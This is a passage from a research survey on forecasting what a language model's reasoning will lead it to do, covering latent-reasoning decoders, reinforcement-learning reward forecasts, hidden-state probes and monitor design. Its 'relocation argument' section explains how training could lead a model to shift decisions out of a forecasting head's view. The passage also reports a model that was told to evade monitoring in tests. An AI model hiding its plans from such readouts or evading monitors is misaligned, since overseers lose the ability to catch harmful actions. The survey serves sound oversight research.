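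Adding this loss raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.6% to 44.8% in GPT-2, slightly above the 42.7% for written reasoning. CODI gained only 0.6 points in GPT-2 but 3 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Making the vectors readable didn't reduce accuracy in these tests. The main model doesn't need the decoder to generate answers, but an overseer could use it to read the vectors as equations.

A correct equation would still not prove that the model used that step, because the loss trains a vector to contain the step whether or not the answer depends on it. The method also needs written solutions to learn from, as Coconut and CODI do. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their success at decoding may result from such training, and that the same tools may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

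## Using forecasts to explain a reasoning trace

A decoder trained on a latent vector can write out the step a model is taking, but an overseer usually wants to know what the reasoning will lead the model to do. Suppose a model asked to free up disk space begins 4,000 tokens of reasoning. If it could report after the first hundred tokens that it will probably delete the original files, a person could stop it before it acted. They could also check whether the written reasoning leads to the action it forecast.

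Researchers have built reports like this for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by acting in an environment and collecting rewards.

### Expected rewards and events, step by step

Many of these agents choose actions by estimating a Q-value, the total future reward they expect after an action, with later rewards counting for less. Very different futures can have the same Q-value. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a chest worth 4. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, flying down has a Q-value of 3.52 and flying up 3.26.

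The method replaces the single number with a list that has one entry per time step. For flying down, the list is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81. For flying up, it is 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26. The agent adds up each list and picks the action with the larger sum, so the list is part of how it decides. A person can see that both routes earn 4 points and that the drone picks the coins because they come sooner.

Each entry has its own training target. If $q_i(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward expected $i$ steps after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the target is

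$$\gamma\, q_{i-1}(s_{t+1}, a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount of 0.95 and $a'$ is the best action in the next state. After the drone's first move down, the first coin is due immediately, so its entry in the new list is 1. Training therefore pulls its entry in the old list toward 0.95. The first entry in each list has the actual reward as its target, and a final entry collects everything beyond the end of the list.

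Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents this way with little effect on their scores. On one Space Invaders screen, the agent predicted rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead with high confidence, but spread its prediction of the fourth reward over steps 30 to 40. The researchers could also identify which parts of the screen influenced each predicted reward. In Breakout, the agent relied mainly on the ball to predict the reward one step ahead, and more on the remaining bricks for the reward 40 steps ahead.

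The sum alone doesn't guarantee that the list is right. A list with the whole 3.52 in its last entry would also send the drone down, but it would be wrong about when the coins arrive. Towers and colleagues found that training only on the sum failed to recover the correct list. The timing is reliable only because training compares every entry with the rewards the environment gives.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo et al., 2025) forecasts events instead of rewards. For each action, its explainer gives the probability that an event such as a pickup will happen at each later step. The paper tests this on a simulated taxi that, with each move, burns one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a pickup around steps 4 and 5 and a drop-off around steps 9 and 10. With 9 units, it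 showed refuelling between steps 4 and 12 and no pickup before step 18. A person could see from the two forecasts that the taxi had learned a threshold for refuelling.

Ruggeri and colleagues trained these explainers after freezing the taxi's behavior, so the explainers don't affect how it drives. The researchers then compared the forecasts with exact probabilities, which they could calculate because the simulation was small. The average squared errors were all below 0.001. The largest single errors reached 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and 0.78 for actions it didn't choose, so the explainers are less reliable for answering "why not go east instead?" than "what happens next?"

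### What changes when the future is text

Someone explaining a taxi's behaviour can list the important events in advance. But a language model's next event is a token, and few single tokens mean much to an overseer. A program or a person has to recognise the useful events, such as "deletes the original" or "answers B", in the finished text.

The exact token at which an event occurs also matters less in a reasoning trace, because the same decision might come at token 300 or token 3,000 depending on how wordy the model is. The probability of the event at any one token would then be tiny, even if the event were almost certain to happen eventually. A forecast of whether the event will happen in a given sentence, or anywhere in the rest of the response, would be easier to use.

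A language model also has no counterpart to the drone's Q-value, because it can choose its next token without using any forecast of the whole response.

An advantage of text is that anyone with access to the model can sample many continuations from the same point. If the model deletes the original in 70 of 100 continuations, a good forecast of deletion should be near 0.7. This check would take a lot of compute for long traces, since 100 continuations of 4,000 tokens add up to 400,000 tokens, but a developer could use it to train and test a readout that needs less compute.

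The prediction heads in today's models forecast only a few tokens ahead. Even a four-token forecast covers only a thousandth of a 4,000-token trace. Methods that need no extra training don't forecast further ahead. In *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026) append placeholder vectors to the input of a frozen next-token model and read predictions at those positions. They mostly used one or two placeholders, which forecast one or two tokens past the next. This speeds up generation, but an overseer would learn almost nothing from it about how the reasoning will end.

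### Decoding the next paragraph

*ParaScopes* tries to decode a whole paragraph from a language model's hidden states at the paragraph break before it. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 3B. One method copies the hidden states at the break into a run of the same model with an otherwise blank prompt, then lets the model generate text. Another trains a linear map from the hidden states to the vector that a separate text autoencoder would assign to the coming paragraph. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the predicted vector into text.

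In the baselines, the model received a blank prompt, with or without the first few tokens of the real paragraph. Similarity in the table is based on text embeddings. The other columns show the percentage of predictions that a judge model rated as at least related in subject to the real paragraph, or as sharing at least some supporting facts with it.

| Prediction made from | Similarity | Related subject | Shared supporting facts |
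|---|---|---|---|
| First tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 (5 tokens) | 51 (10 tokens) | 17 (5 tokens) |
| Copied hidden states | 0.43 | 43 | 15 |
| Linear map and decoder | 0.55 | 76 | 3 |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 | 99 | 79 |

With a blank prompt and no revealed tokens, the similarity was 0.20. So the hidden states contain about as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens do. The linear map recovered the subject well but the details poorly, so, like a word-set head, it could fail to show which file a model was about to delete.

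The baselines also leave out the text so far, which an overseer would have. Someone who had read the prompt could often guess the subject of the next paragraph without a decoder. When the model wrote the paragraph from the full text, the similarity was 0.82, far higher than with either decoder, but this required generating one paragraph.

Forecasts of whole documents were less accurate. A linear map was used to predict an outline of the coming response from the hidden states just after the prompt. The outlines matched the response's subject at least moderately 54% of the time, but only 24% shared even basic details with the response.

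In Gemma 2 9B, the next paragraph's subject became readable only at the paragraph break. Across 20 pairs of topics, the decoded text's similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. *ParaScopes* takes this as moderate evidence that the model doesn't plan far ahead. But the model may keep the second topic at an earlier position, such as the words in the prompt that ask for it, and retrieve it when needed. In that case, a decoder at the end of the first paragraph would miss a plan that was already available.

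### Predicting properties of a whole response

An overseer may not need the text of a response in advance if a readout can predict the one property that matters. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small nonlinear probes on the hidden states of the prompt to predict six properties of the response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of reasoning steps
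- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice answer would follow a written explanation
- whether an answer would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The classes were balanced, so guessing would be right 25% of the time for the four animals, 20% for the five answers and 50% for each of the two yes-or-no properties. The probes did better than guessing on all of these tasks, in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For models tuned to follow instructions, predicted lengths and step counts also correlated strongly with the real ones. The probes still did better than guessing when Dong and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another.

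Guessing is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores the prompt. One question asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and "populated areas" is among the options, so anyone who reads the question can predict the model's answer. A fairer baseline would be a separate model that predicts the response from the same prompt without access to the hidden states.

A model's own forecast of its output can be less accurate than a probe of its hidden states, at least for length. When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their answers, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most tuned models did only slightly better. The probes did much better than both groups of models.

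The probes for the animal and for correctness did well at the start of a response, worse in the middle and better again near the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model plans broadly, then attends to local details, then settles the outcome. But they trained the probes at the start of the response, and the same information may take a different form later. They also do not establish whether the information affects the response.

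### Forecasting the end of a reasoning trace

Forecasts of a final answer or action come closest to what the overseer in the disk-space example wants. *MicroLens* (2026) gives a clear example using the logit lens, which applies a model's output head to hidden states below the top layer. Gemma-3-4B had to work out a country and then name its capital. At the question mark, "Canberra" was already the top-ranked word by layer 27 of 34, well before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

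Such early answers are easiest to find when the model doesn't need to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested linear probes on five tuned models just before they began to reason. It scored the probes by how reliably they ranked "yes" cases above "no" cases, where guessing would score 0.5. On questions about whether a social interaction was acceptable, the probes scored at least 0.993, and written reasoning made little difference to the models' accuracy. On logical deduction, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88, and writing out the reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

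A good forecast should produce that pattern. If a model works out its answer in writing, there is no settled answer to read beforehand, so the readout should be uncertain. But this also means the overseer is least likely to get an early warning on problems that take real reasoning, where it would help most.

An early forecast can also go out of date. Esakkiraja and colleagues probed reasoning models' decisions to use a tool. They found that the decision read before the reasoning matched the one read at the end just over 80% of the time. The probes also became less accurate early in the reasoning and then recovered. The researchers trained a separate probe for each position, so a change in how the model stores the decision can't easily explain the dip.

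*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds when the answer settles without using hidden states. It cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and makes the model answer at once. In the problem about Anne's age, a model cut off after "10 − 4 = 6" might confidently answer 6, and answer 8 only after the next step. The method records whether the model has no confident answer yet, a confident answer that it will abandon, or its final one. The forecast is in plain words, but it shows what the model would answer if interrupted, which may differ from what it would conclude if it continued.

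Any of these readouts has to provide information that a reader couldn't get from the text. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) makes the right comparison by giving another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reasoning so far and asking which answer the first model will choose. It tells Gemini not to solve the question and warns that discussing an option isn't the same as favouring it. If a probe can't predict the answer better than Gemini does, an overseer could do just as well by reading the trace.

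### Four tests for a forecast

For a forecast to count as an explanation of what a model is doing, it should pass four tests:

1. It matches what the model goes on to write, more often than a forecast from the text alone does.
2. It changes when the goal changes.
3. Altering the hidden state behind it alters the output in the way the forecast would suggest.
4. It still passes the other tests after later reinforcement learning.

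The goal test is weak if the goal is in the prompt, because anyone reading the prompt would change their forecast too. A stronger version would train two models to have different goals and then show them the same prompt. The table lists which tests researchers have run on the main kinds of readout.

| Readout | Matches output | Follows a changed goal | Altering the state alters the output | After reinforcement learning |
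|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token heads | Yes, over a few tokens | No test | No test in large models | No test |
| Rhyme probes at the line break | Often | Yes, for different rhymes | Clearly in 1 of 14 models | No test |
| *ParaScopes* decoders | Subject more than details | Yes, when the topic changed | Only in the decoding run | No test |
| Response probes | Better than guessing | No test | No test | No test |
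| Tool-use and answer probes | Often, before any reasoning | No test | Yes, when steering continued throughout | No test |
| Latent arithmetic vectors | Often, on short problems | Yes, when numbers changed | Yes, in short problems | No test |
| Written goals | Varies with the task | Yes, on small graphs | Yes, with a supplied goal | No test |

*ParaScopes* reports a result that looks causal but doesn't pass the third test. The prompts asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. The researchers mixed layers from the two runs' hidden states at the paragraph break, and the decoded text shifted between the topics, mostly because of layers 25 to 35 out of 42. But they inserted the mixed states into a run with a blank prompt, whereas in the original run the model could still have read the topic from its instructions.

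The steering results are stronger. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, which reversed none of the tool decisions. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering along random directions of equal size, especially in the larger models. In both experiments, though, the steering continued while the model wrote, so neither isolates the effect of the state that the early forecast came from.

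The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues compared base and tuned models but trained new probes for each. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained their probes on models that had already learned to reason. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect. It uses the logit lens to measure a model's commitment to an answer after every step, compares this with what has been revealed in the text so far, and uses matched pairs of models to study what reasoning training changes. The logit lens needs no training, so researchers can apply the same readout to both models in a pair.

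The choice of readout still affects which commitments are found. In that study, a method that decodes a hidden state by copying it into another prompt agreed with the logit lens on about three-quarters of steps. In nearly all the disagreements, only the copying method found a commitment. If the share of early commitments changed after training, a researcher would have to check whether the model was committing at a different point or only encoding its commitments in a form that one readout detects more or less easily.

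### The relocation argument

A developer might train a model with a head that accurately forecasts the outcome of the model's reasoning. According to the relocation argument, the accuracy of these forecasts would give an overseer no reason to think the model's intentions had become more explicit.

The head may make the prediction itself, as a flexible probe can. If it learns that requests about disk space often end in deletion, its forecast could be right even when the model hasn't formed a plan.

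Training doesn't discourage this. With a forecasting head, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda L_{\text{forecast}}$$

and both terms depend only on what comes out of the model. One model might make its decision in the state that the head reads. Another might decide in lower layers and send a copy of the result to the head. If the two models produce the same text and the same forecasts, they have the same loss, and training has no reason to prefer the first. The copy could also leave things out, as long as the omissions don't affect the forecasts that training scores.

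Acting on the forecasts can make them less reliable. Suppose an overseer stops every run in which the head predicts deletion, and reinforcement learning rewards completed tasks. The model can earn more reward by deleting less, or by deleting just as often from hidden states where the head fails to predict deletion. If the second change is easier to learn, training will produce it without anyone designing the deception. The forecasts would still look accurate on ordinary tasks, where nobody had a reason to stop the model. On this view, the objective produces a good readout but doesn't ensure that it reveals the plans an overseer would stop.

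The best reply begins with the point that a forecast can warn of an action without explaining it. The taxi's explainers don't influence the taxi, but they correctly predict that it will refuel. An overseer who wants to prevent a deletion can use any forecast that reliably predicts it, wherever the decision takes place. Heads trained to match the model's own next-token distribution help because they learn to forecast the model rather than the training data.

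Developers can also remove much of the model's incentive to hide its plans. They can train the readout only after the model is fully trained and frozen, as Ruggeri and colleagues did with the taxi. No gradient from the forecast then reaches the model, so it can't learn to shape its hidden states for the readout. Keeping the forecast out of the reward, and out of any rule that decides which runs get rewarded, prevents the model from learning to do this through rewards. To test whether the readout is making its own predictions rather than reading the model's plan, developers can train an equally large readout on the text alone and measure how much less accurate it is.

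Researchers who want a forecast to explain a model's output can make the output depend on that forecast. The drone, for example, has to add up its list of expected rewards to choose an action. A language model could similarly feed its forecast back into generation, or generate text from a written goal that people can edit to see whether the text changes. The model might still reach the same decision by another route, so researchers would need to block the readable route and check that the behavior disappears.

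This reply gives a good case for forecasts as warnings. It does much less for the idea that a training objective can make plans explicit, because its strongest safeguard is to keep the forecast from training the model at all. Goel and colleagues' results point the same way, since their frozen next-token models produced short forecasts without any new objective. (Those forecasts still involve extra computation at the placeholder positions, so they don't show that the model had already made them.)

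### Reading the written reasoning instead

For now, written reasoning gives an overseer far more information than any of these forecasts. It can run to thousands of tokens, it needs no decoder, and it becomes part of the model's input as the model works. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* shows that written reasoning can affect the final answer even when the model already has one. On questions about anachronisms, where models barely needed to reason, replacing their reasoning with a misleading version changed the answer more than half the time in every model tested.

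A reasoning trace is still an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning before it is valid, let alone that the model used it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, when steering changed an answer, the models sometimes supported the new answer with an invented premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

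Written reasoning may also be getting harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, according to the company's safety overview, so they are better evidence of what Astra can conceal than of what it usually does. The overview also reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and says that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

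Changes in architecture could move more of the reasoning out of the text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token, alarmed several safety experts. They worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

Forecasts from hidden states become more valuable as written reasoning becomes less readable, but no more trustworthy. For now, they would be most useful as a second source alongside the reasoning trace. If the trace is about compressing files but the forecast is that the model will delete them, a person has a specific reason to look closer. Developers could measure this benefit by giving one monitor the written reasoning and another both the reasoning and the forecast, then counting how many more harmful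 actions the second monitor catches at the same rate of false alarms.
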